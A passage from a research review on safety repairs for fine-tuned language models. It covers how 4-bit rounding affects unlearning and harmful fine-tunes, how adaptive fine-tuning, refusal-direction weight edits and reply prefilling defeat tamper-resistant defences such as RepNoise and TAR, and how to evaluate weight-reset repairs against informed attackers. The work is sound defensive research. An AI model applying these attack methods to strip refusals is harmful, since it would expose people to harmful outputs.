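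Developers keep weight changes very small during unlearning to protect the model's other abilities, so rounding gives the original and unlearned models nearly the same weights. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) measured this on Llama 3.2 1B. With two methods that edit the whole model, only 0.7% and 0.9% of the edited weights crossed into a different rounding interval.

Rounding to 4 bits doesn't always bring the knowledge back. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 2 7B on the same benchmark. Their results show little recovery, although they also describe 4-bit rounding as a way to undo unlearning. One of their models scored zero for reproducing the novels both before and after rounding, and its score on questions about them fell from 36.3 to 28.8. Rounding mainly damaged performance on material the model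 was supposed to keep.

#### What rounding might do to a spread attack

A defender's small change to a model's weights can fail when someone compresses the model, and an attacker's could too. If a harmful fine-tune changes each weight by much less than a rounding step, a recipient who runs the model at 4 bits might remove much of the harm without knowing it was there. The spread fine-tunes in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* made less than 40% of the total weight change that ordinary harmful fine-tunes made, so they could be especially vulnerable to this rounding.

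The attacker might then face a trade-off, since larger changes to fewer weights survive rounding better but are easier to find with a selection rule. Zhang, Wang and colleagues made unlearning survive rounding by making larger changes to only the most relevant parts of the network. With this method, another model's score for reproducing the novels was 16.6 before rounding and 16.4 after.

However, spreading a change across many weights does not seem to make it fragile by itself. If 10,000 weights are scattered evenly across their rounding intervals and each is raised by 5% of a step, about 9,500 round to the same value as before and the other 500 move by a full step. The total change is 500 steps before rounding and the same after, give or take about 4%. The harm survives if it depends only on this total, as it does when every weight is equally sensitive.

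Rounding can also preserve a weight change and still alter what a fine-tuned model does. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) studied models that had picked up a preference for pandas in fine-tuning. Two 4-bit rounding methods each preserved over 99% of the weight change but had opposite effects on the preference. Rounding only the output layer to 3 bits lowered the preference from 53–56% to 41–42%, even though fine-tuning had not changed that layer.

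*Not All 4-bit Quantizers Are Equal* (2026) found something similar with private information that small models had memorised during fine-tuning. After one kind of rounding, all 100 attempts to extract the information failed, although the weight change was almost intact. The paper also notes that a fresh fine-tune typically changes weights by about as much as a 4-bit step, while minimal unlearning changes them by much less. An ordinary harmful fine-tune is therefore probably less vulnerable to rounding than the unlearning that Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested.

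A direct test would compare an ordinary harmful fine-tune with a spread one that has the same harmful rate and task performance. Researchers would round both to 8 and 4 bits with several methods, then measure the harmful rate, task performance and the share of weights that cross a rounding boundary. They would also need to round the original model, because rounding alone might affect refusals. Spreading would have a real drawback if the spread fine-tune lost its harmful behaviour at 4 bits while the ordinary one kept it.

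Repaired models also need to be tested after rounding, which could shift the balance between the restored refusals and the remaining harmful changes. Even if rounding breaks attacks spread across many weights, a publisher who expects recipients to round the model could prepare for it, as the attackers in *Fewer Weights, More Problems* prepared for pruning.

### Tamper-resistant training

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined two well-known defences that developers build into a model before release. RepNoise pushes the model's hidden states for harmful questions towards random noise. TAR simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so the attacks fail.

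RepNoise's developers reported that a model protected by their method still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi, Wei and colleagues used the same model, code and data, but shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. In two of three settings, the worst run produced about as much harm as the same attack on an undefended model. When they switched to a widely used training program, the defence gave almost no protection.

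TAR had passed most of 28 tests, but 20 of them were variations of one attack on the same dataset. Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated three of these tests. In the original paper, two had recovered none of the unlearned biology knowledge and one had recovered part of it. When repeated, the best of five attempts exceeded 60% accuracy in every test, close to the model's score before TAR. They found that the defence seemed to rely on fine-tuning becoming unstable in its first few steps, which an attacker can avoid.

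Researchers could recover some of the harmful ability from an early version of TAR without fine-tuning. The model scored about 25% on the biology questions in the standard format, but over 45% when they used its usual chat format and read its full answers. The next version fixed this but became too cautious about harmless biology. Fine-tuning on data without the restricted content largely restored the harmful ability under both RepNoise and TAR, so neither method had removed it.

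#### Attacks that take the defence into account

Each of the 15 defences that Zloczower and colleagues surveyed uses one of two strategies. Twelve use what they call anchoring, which tries to stop harmful fine-tuning from making progress. The other three use self-destruction, which lets the fine-tuning succeed but ruins the model's general abilities along the way.

The developers had mostly planned for an attacker who wants only harmful answers. Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the defences against an attacker who also wants to keep the model useful. The table shows some of their results, measured by how many percentage points the harmful rate rose from its level before the attack. The ordinary attacks used the settings from each defence's own paper.

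| Defence | Strategy | Model | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Anchoring | Llama 2 7B | −0.2 | 70.1 |
| Vaccine | Anchoring | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.6 | 70.7 |
| Booster | Anchoring | Llama 3.1 8B | 34.0 | 41.6 |
| VAA | Anchoring | Qwen3 8B | 43.9 | 23.9 |
| CTRAP | Self-destruction | Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5 | 37.5 |
| SDD | Self-destruction | Llama 3.1 8B | 78.5 | 69.3 |

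The adaptive attack raised the average harmful rate in every case, by 20 to 74 points, and the models mostly kept their general abilities. The results for Vaccine on Llama 2 and for CTRAP show how misleading it can be to test a defence only with an ordinary attack. But several defences had already failed against ordinary attacks, and in two of these rows the adaptive attack did less damage than the ordinary one. The adaptive attack also used far more harmful data than some of the ordinary attacks, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from adapting to the defence.

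Zloczower and colleagues explain the failures by saying that the protection is local. One common type of anchoring, for example, trains the model to keep the following quantity low, where $L_{\text{align}}$ is high if the model becomes unsafe or stops being useful:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \rho} L_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta)$$

This protects every model within a distance $\rho$ of the released weights, but there may be harmful and capable models further away. A second attack, which took a different route out of the neighbourhood of the starting weights, raised SDD's harmful rate by 64 to 71 points on three models. Zloczower and colleagues conjecture that no defence will last if it only blocks access to a harmful ability that the model still has. They add that removing such abilities currently reduces general performance too much.

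#### Attacks without fine-tuning

An attacker may not need to fine-tune a model that still contains the harmful knowledge. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests TAR and SEAM, a self-destruction defence, against two older attacks. One edits the weights to suppress a direction associated with refusal, and the other starts the model's reply with a few compliant words.

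On Llama 3.1 8B, editing the weights raised the success rate on one benchmark from 2% to 73% for SEAM and from 5% to 26% for TAR. The undefended model's rate rose from 13% to 85%. These figures count a question as answered if any of 96 edited versions answered it. When the researchers picked one version in advance, the rates were 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR.

TAR's resistance came with a large drop in its score on a general knowledge test, from 68.0% for the undefended model to 47.4%. The resistance also didn't hold in a second set of experiments with a different set-up, where the same kind of edit succeeded against TAR 83% of the time. Kuo and colleagues conclude that defences that leave harmful knowledge in place will remain open to simple attacks.

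### Which explanations apply to a repair made afterwards

A reset restores refusals without removing what the model learned in its original training, so a repaired model is as vulnerable to these attacks as the original aligned model was. This matters little for a fine-tuning service that doesn't release the weights. But someone who repairs a model from a hub may later round its weights to 4 bits. If most of the harmful fine-tune is still in place, that rounding might bring the harmful answers back, as might further fine-tuning.

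A restorer also benefits when fine-tuning suppresses refusals without removing them. Guo and colleagues, for example, needed only fifty safety examples to bring refusals back after harmless fine-tuning. Their result doesn't show whether restoration is as easy after an attacker has tried to prevent it. Harmless fine-tuning involves no such attempt, whereas the developers of the unlearning methods had at least tried to make the knowledge hard to recover.

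The locality explanation applies less directly to weight resets. Tamper-resistant training fails when fine-tuning moves the model away from the protected weights, but a reset is applied after fine-tuning and can return any selected weight to its original value, regardless of how far it moved or what path it took.

But gradient-based saliency is local in a different sense. A gradient describes the effect of a small change, while a reset can be a large one. Suppose each of two weights had an original value of 0 and adds

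$$\frac{w^2}{1+w^2}$$

to the loss that a repair tries to lower. If fine-tuning has moved one weight to 0.5 and the other to 10, their gradients are 0.64 and 0.002. A rule that ranks by gradient resets the first weight, which lowers the loss by 0.20. Resetting the second would have lowered it by 0.99. Yang and colleagues' repair recomputes its gradients every round and so might reach the second weight eventually, but a weight with such a small gradient could stay near the bottom of the ranking until the budget runs out. No one has shown that harmful fine-tunes produce many weights like this.

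The findings about testing apply almost unchanged to safety restoration that resets weights. RepNoise and TAR looked strong against fixed attacks until other researchers varied the attack. Yang and colleagues' repair has been tested only against fixed attacks.

### The value of raising an attacker's costs

Defenders can argue that imperfect protection is still useful. Qi, Wei and colleagues accept that safeguards like RepNoise and TAR may make attacks harder in some cases, and that weaker safeguards could still stop people from removing refusals by accident. They compare the problem to rating a safe. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, which is useful to know even though the safe will eventually open.

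Kuo and colleagues found some evidence of such a benefit in their second set of experiments. Harmful fine-tuning succeeded 76.6% of the time on an undefended Llama 3.1 8B and 50.4% with TAR. Adding their own training against weight edits lowered the success rate to 43.0%.

If anyone can download the model, though, forcing an attacker to retry may add very little work. Zloczower and colleagues estimate that one attack on a model with 7 or 8 billion weights takes roughly one hour on a single GPU, so a defence that forces an attacker to try five times adds about four hours. Once one attempt works, the attacker can share the result, and others can use it without repeating the attack.

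A customer of a fine-tuning service has to pay for each attempt as a separate training job, and the provider can keep a record of the attempts and close the account. A repair that an informed customer could beat only after many tries might therefore still be worth running. A publisher on a hub doesn't face this pressure. Nobody has yet measured how many attempts an informed attacker would need to beat a reset.

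## What a credible robustness evaluation requires

None of the 125 models that Yang and colleagues repaired came from an informed attacker, so repairing more models like them would not show how well the resets withstand one. Testing that requires a different kind of evaluation, and researchers in another area of machine learning worked out most of the rules for it between 2017 and 2020.

### Lessons from adversarial examples

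An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Developers proposed many defences and tested them against standard attacks. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner got past ten published methods for detecting such inputs. A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on "obfuscated gradients", meaning that they made the gradient useless to an attacker without making the classifier much harder to fool. Attacks that accounted for this broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

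In 2019, Carlini and colleagues turned these lessons into a checklist, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. But in 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences whose developers had tried to test them against adaptive attackers. They found that attacks have to be fitted to each defence, and that no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) made the same point about language models. Its attacks beat twelve defences against jailbreaks and similar manipulation, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

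Zloczower and colleagues brought this approach to fine-tuning. They write that results against an attacker who pursues only harmful answers should be read as "best-case estimates, not as evidence of security". They used the same attack on all six defences without tuning it to any, and the 2020 work suggests that an attacker who studied one defence closely might do better.

### What the attacker controls and knows

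An evaluation should specify whether the attacker supplies training data or finished weights, because a repair that works against a customer who supplies data may fail against a publisher who sets the weights directly. It should also state what the attacker knows, which Yang and colleagues do not specify.

It is safest to assume that the attacker knows the rule for selecting which weights to reset. Cryptographers have long assumed that an opponent knows everything about a system except a secret key. A reset has no real key, but the defender could keep secret the recovery prompts (the harmful prompts used to compute the scores) and any random choices the repair makes.

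Evaluators can measure how much keeping the defender's prompts secret helps by running the attack twice, once with those prompts and once with prompts the attacker has collected. For resets, secrecy probably helps little, because other harmful prompts give nearly the same harmful direction, even when they cover only two kinds of harm.

If a repair picks at random among several rules for selecting weights, the attacker should know the rules and their probabilities but not which rule will be picked, and evaluators should repair each harmful fine-tune many times. The results they should report depend on the setting. A service that repairs a model once needs to know the chance that the harm survives. On a hub, many recipients may each repair the same adapter, so if the harm survives one repair in five, about a fifth of them end up with a harmful model.

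### What counts as a successful attack

An attacker wants a model that is still harmful after the repair and still good at its task. Let $H_b(A)$ be the harmful rate of fine-tune $A$ after a repair with restoration budget $b$, and let $T_b(A)$ be its task performance. If the defender will accept a harmful rate of at most $h$ and task performance of at least $t$, the attack succeeds when no budget satisfies both conditions:

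$$\text{for every } b:\quad H_b(A) > h \ \text{ or }\ T_b(A) < t$$

An evaluation should test several reset budgets and measure both the harmful rate and the task score at each. Suppose a fine-tune scores 90 on its task, and the defender will accept a score as low as 86 and a harmful rate as high as 5%. Resetting 4% of the weights leaves a score of 89 and a harmful rate of 40%, so a test at that budget alone would count the attack as a success. But if resetting 10% lowers the harmful rate to 3% and the score to 87, the defender can stop the attack by resetting more weights. If the score falls to 70 instead, and no other budget meets both limits, the attack succeeds. Evaluators can measure the task score because they choose the task, though a fine-tuning service may be unable to measure performance on its customer's task.

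Measuring capability as well as refusals also catches repairs that destroy the model. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeTune, a software library that runs the same tests on repairs and other defences from many papers. One of the methods, SCRUB, reduced a model's score on school mathematics to zero, which a test of refusals alone would have missed.

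Arazzi and colleagues combine safety and usefulness in a single score using the harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low. They use it because an ordinary average would reward a tool that leaves the adapter almost untouched. Their aggressive translator cut attack success on Mistral 7B from 74% to 18% by one measure, but the model's accuracy on professional questions fell by 43 points. The harmonic mean penalises this, but evaluators should also publish both parts, since a single number does not show which part was low.

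### Curves over the budget, and the worst results

Most repairs have a setting for how much they change, and results at one setting can mislead. Huang and colleagues measured Antidote at several budgets after fine-tuning a model on film reviews:

| Weights deleted | Harmful rate | Accuracy on reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73.6% | 95.0% |
| 5% | 68.7% | 94.5% |
| 10% | 64.6% | 93.4% |
| 15% | 58.9% | 91.1% |
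| 25% | 57.0% | 80.1% |

Raising the share deleted from 1% to 15% lowers the harmful rate by 14.7 points and accuracy by 3.9 points. Raising it from 15% to 25% lowers the harmful rate by only another 1.9 points and accuracy by another 11.0. This suggests that the rule achieves most of its possible reduction in the harmful rate by 15%, and that a defender facing a worse fine-tune could not compensate simply by deleting more.

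A curve can also show that a default budget is a poor choice. In the one comparison of budgets that Yang and colleagues report, the default and half the default left almost the same average harmful rate, but the default lowered task performance by 3.6 points, compared with 1.7 for half the default. They conclude that larger budgets improve alignment and reduce task performance, but neither trend is clear on these five models.

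A stronger repair can make a model less safe. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical consultations, which cut its refusal rate from 87.0% to 57.5%. They then added a safety vector to its weights. At full strength, the vector lowered the refusal rate further, to 13.5%, and cut medical accuracy from about 51% to 20.7%. Scaled to 0.2, it raised the refusal rate to 72.0% and hardly changed accuracy.

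Evaluators need to plot curves for attacked models as well as ordinary fine-tunes, because an informed attacker is trying to change the curve.

An average over several runs doesn't show how harmful the worst run was, and an attacker cares most about that run because they can keep it and discard the others. When Zloczower and colleagues attacked a defence called VAA on Qwen3 8B, the harmful rate rose by an average of 23.9 points over three runs, with a standard deviation of 28.5. For the spread to be that large, at least one run must have raised the rate by 40 points or more.

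An average improvement can also hide individual prompts that got worse. Across the 14 public adapters that Arazzi and colleagues repaired, 207 of 1,000 replies went from harmful to safe, but 61 went from safe to harmful. That is an average improvement of about 15 percentage points, but someone who needs a particular prompt to stay safe can't rely on it.

### Controls for the selection rule

A repair may work for reasons other than its rule for selecting weights. The simplest check is to reset the same number of weights at random. If that worked about as well, an attacker would gain little by evading the rule, and something else would have to explain the repair's success, such as a slight weakening of the whole fine-tune. A second control resets the weights that fine-tuning changed most, without using the harmful prompts. Yang and colleagues report neither control. Huang and colleagues ranked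 weights by size alone, and this came within about three points of Antidote's full rule.

NeWTral doesn't select weights, but Arazzi and colleagues ran an equivalent control by training a simpler network on the same pairs of adapters and comparing it with their cautious translator. Both moved adapters about a quarter of the distance to the safe version and preserved the same amount of knowledge, but the translator lowered attack success by 19 to 23 points more. The direction of the correction therefore matters as well as its size.

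A full reset is a useful control because it shows how much of the task performance came from fine-tuning. Qwen 7B already scored 66.6% at detecting AI-written abstracts before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on data that included harmful examples raised this to 97.9%, and resetting selected weights lowered it to 93.5%. That loss is about 4% of the fine-tuned score, which is within the limit Yang and colleagues set, but it is 14% of the gain from fine-tuning. The two measures are the same on database queries, where the original model scored zero.

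Evaluators should also compare any repair with plain training on refusals, which takes little compute and needs no selection rule. Yang and colleagues ran a similar test by mixing refusals into the fine-tuning data. When the refusals came from the same source as the harmful examples, the average harmful rate was 7.3%, compared with 3.1% for resets, but task performance stayed at 96.8%, while the resets lowered it to 93.1%. A provider that receives a finished model can't change its training data, however, so the missing control is to train the finished model on refusals to the same 256 prompts that the resets use.

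### Checking that the attack is strong

A repair can pass a test because the attack was weak, so the 2019 checklist includes checks on the attack itself. One is that giving the attacker more time, data or knowledge should never make the attack less successful, since the attacker can ignore the extra help.

The adaptive attack by Zloczower and colleagues fails this check in two cases, where it did less damage than the ordinary attack. An attacker who knows the defence could have used the ordinary attack instead, so evaluators should report the strongest result across all the attacks they tried.

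Another check is to remove the attacker's limits. An attacker who can set every weight freely, knows every random choice and does not care about the customer's task should be able to beat a repair that resets 4% of the weights. If this attacker fails, the most likely explanation is a faulty attack. The opposite check is to reset every weight, which no attack can survive. If the model still seems more harmful than the original afterwards, the test is faulty.

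The attacked model must also be harmful before the repair, because otherwise a low harmful rate afterwards isn't evidence that the repair worked. Resets need extra care because they don't respond smoothly to small changes in the fine-tune. A gradient-based attack could fail for that reason alone, even if the repair isn't hard to beat, much as attacks on image classifiers did before 2018.

### Measuring the harm that remains

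Benchmarks of harmful questions can give very different results for the same model. Seth and colleagues tested a Llama 3.1 8B model after medical fine-tuning, and it refused 79.5% of the prompts in one benchmark and 22.1% in another. Their library averages results across seven benchmarks and separately reports refusals of harmless prompts that sound alarming.

Even seven benchmarks can miss a harm specific to one use of a model. In a case study, the same researchers fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Refusals of general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, but the share of replies that justified a decision by a protected attribute such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. A repair then raised general refusals to 93.5%, higher than in the original model, but 91.7% of replies were still biased. The percentages suggest that the bias test may have used as few as 24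 prompts, but that is enough to show that the problem remained.

For this reason, evaluators should hold back some kinds of harm when they compute a repair's scores, then test the repair on those kinds. Yang and colleagues similarly computed the harmful direction from as few as two categories and tested on all fourteen, and the harmful rate mostly changed by less than two points. Arazzi and colleagues left whole professional subjects out of their translator's training, which raised attack success on those subjects by 0.7 to 6.7 points according to one judge. Antidote's main experiments have no such separation. The harmful training examples, the text for scoring weights, the test questions and the judge all come from BeaverTails. The examples don't overlap, but a weakness in that collection could affect every part of the test.

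A credible evaluation needs more than one judge, because judges can disagree widely. Arazzi and colleagues ran three automatic judges on every reply. On Qwen 2.5 7B with adapters trained on safety data, one judge flagged 19.1% of replies as harmful, another flagged 1.4%, and the third, a search for refusal phrases, found none in 0.8%. Depending on the judge, a reader would have concluded that the adapters were quite safe or that they answered nearly one harmful question in five. Arazzi and colleagues also checked whether the replies were coherent. After the repair, 2.8% of replies to misuse prompts were empty or nonsensical, compared with 2.7% before, so the repair did not reduce harm by making the model incoherent.

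Finally, evaluators should fine-tune the repaired model and the original aligned model on the same harmless data to see whether the repaired one loses its refusals sooner. Seth and colleagues list as an open question whether repairs remain stable under repeated fine-tuning.

### How many questions and how many attempts

Suppose that something did not happen in $n$ independent trials. The highest probability per trial that is still consistent with this, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

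$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Trials without a single success | Highest plausible chance per trial |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 700 | 0.4% |

A repaired model that gives no harmful answers to 700 questions has a harmful rate of at most about 0.4% on questions like those. But if the 700 are spread evenly over 14 kinds of harm, there are only 50 of each, and the limit for any one kind is 5.8%. The model could therefore be weak in one area despite the low overall limit.

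The 700 answers also describe only one model. Testing whether an attacker can produce a fine-tune that survives the repair requires counting attacks rather than answers. If five independent attacks all fail, each could still have had a chance of success as high as 45%. It takes 59 failures to bring that limit down to 5%, and even then a publisher who can try 20 times in private might have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The tests on 125 models included no such attacks, so they put no limit on an attacker's chance of success.

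The calculation covers only repeats of the same attack with different random choices, not better-designed attacks, so the checks on the attack's strength matter more than the number of runs. In contrast, a single clear success is enough to show that a defense can be defeated. Arazzi and colleagues needed only one adapter to show that an informed publisher can defeat NeWTral.

Small differences between repairs need the same care. A harmful rate of 68% measured on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance could easily explain the gap of about one point between scoring Antidote's weights on harmful text and scoring them on harmless text.

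### How three repairs measure up

The table compares the main experiments on three repairs with this standard.

| Requirement | Yang and colleagues, resets | Huang and colleagues, Antidote | Arazzi and colleagues, NeWTral |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the attacker's access and knowledge | Access only | Access only | Both |
| Tests an attacker who knows the repair | No | No | Yes, on one full adapter, as a case outside its claims |
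| Measures harm and usefulness together | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for the attacked adapter |
| Shows a curve over the budget | Three budgets, one task | Several budgets, one task | No, but compares cautious, blended and aggressive versions |
| Shows worst cases | Results for each model | Results for each setting | Results by model, and some by adapter and prompt |
| Random selection | No | No | Does not apply |
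| Selection by size alone | No | Yes | Does not apply |
| Full reset | Yes, from the original models' scores | No | Does not apply, since the base models had no refusals |
| Training on safety examples | During fine-tuning only | Only within a rival method | During fine-tuning only |
| Tests other kinds of harm | Fewer categories for scoring, two extra test sets | No | Three subjects left out of training, 14 outside adapters |
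| Number of judges for harm | One | One | Three |
| Fine-tunes again after the repair | No | No | No |

None of the three can support a claim of robustness against informed attackers. NeWTral comes closest to the standard, and its test of an informed publisher showed that the repair fails. The other two have no such failure on record, but that is not a good reason to prefer them.

Huang and colleagues tested Antidote while varying the amount of fine-tuning data, its harmful share, the learning rate and the length of training. The harmful rate after repair stayed between about 53% and 69%, which is useful evidence about accidents and careless attackers. Zloczower and colleagues distinguish such tests of routine variation from tests in which someone deliberately changes the training to get round a defence, and a repair that passes the first kind can still fail the second.

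### Cost, testers and publication

Computing time should not stop anyone from running these tests on small models. The faster version of the resets takes 47 minutes on a model with 7 billion weights. Zloczower and colleagues estimate an hour per attack, so 59 attacks, each followed by a repair, would take about 105 hours, plus the time to test the models. The resets work in rounds, so evaluators could save the model after each round and get a curve over the budget from the same run. It takes more effort to study the repair and design an attack to fit it, which requires someone skilled.

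A shared set of tests would spare each research group from building its own. SafeTune already covers over thirty methods, including Antidote and Safe LoRA, and others can add more. But Seth and colleagues ran it only on models fine-tuned with harmless data, and each result comes from a single run. Adding an informed attacker to SafeTune would be valuable, though one general attack could not replace attacks designed for each repair.

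Developers should run the first tests, since they know the repair best and can fix it, but they have a reason to stop looking once their attacks fail. Outside researchers found most of the failures in tamper-resistant training, some by repeating the developers' own experiments with small changes. A fine-tuning service that relies on a repair should therefore pay an independent team to attack the repair. The service can give the team a real customer's access in the first round and full knowledge of the rule for choosing which weights to reset in the second.

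OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss, which fine-tuned the model before release, is a precedent for a developer attacking its own model. The fine-tuned model scored below OpenAI's o3 and added little to what other open models could do. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. The study measured dangerous capability, not whether refusals could be restored, but a service could adopt a similar rule and deploy a repair only after a serious attempt to defeat it.

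A full description of an attack on a repair could be used against anyone who relies on that repair, and researchers have handled this risk differently. Zloczower and colleagues describe their attacks in full and plan to release the code so that others can test new defences with it. Seth and colleagues release models with weakened refusals in stages, but withhold harmful training data and all but a few mild or redacted examples of harmful replies. Their licence also forbids uses that weaken the safety of deployed models.

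There is a reasonable case for publishing an attack in full when nobody depends on the defence yet. Thousands of models without refusals are already available, so the added danger is small, and other researchers need the details to check the result. The case is weaker once a service or a hub runs the repair. Whoever finds the attack could then tell the operator first and publish after the operator has had time to respond, as security researchers do with software flaws. The public report can still give the attacker's access and knowledge, the number of attempts, the full curves and the reason the repair failed, but leave out the attack's training objective and the weights of the models that evaded the repair.

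Evaluators could avoid part of the problem by using harmless refusals as a stand-in for real ones. They would train a model to refuse questions about a topic such as gardening, remove those refusals by fine-tuning, and test whether the repair brings them back. They could then publish everything, including the models, except the attack method. Refusals learned this way may be easier or harder to restore than real ones, so evaluators would need to run a few private tests on real refusals to confirm that the two behave alike.
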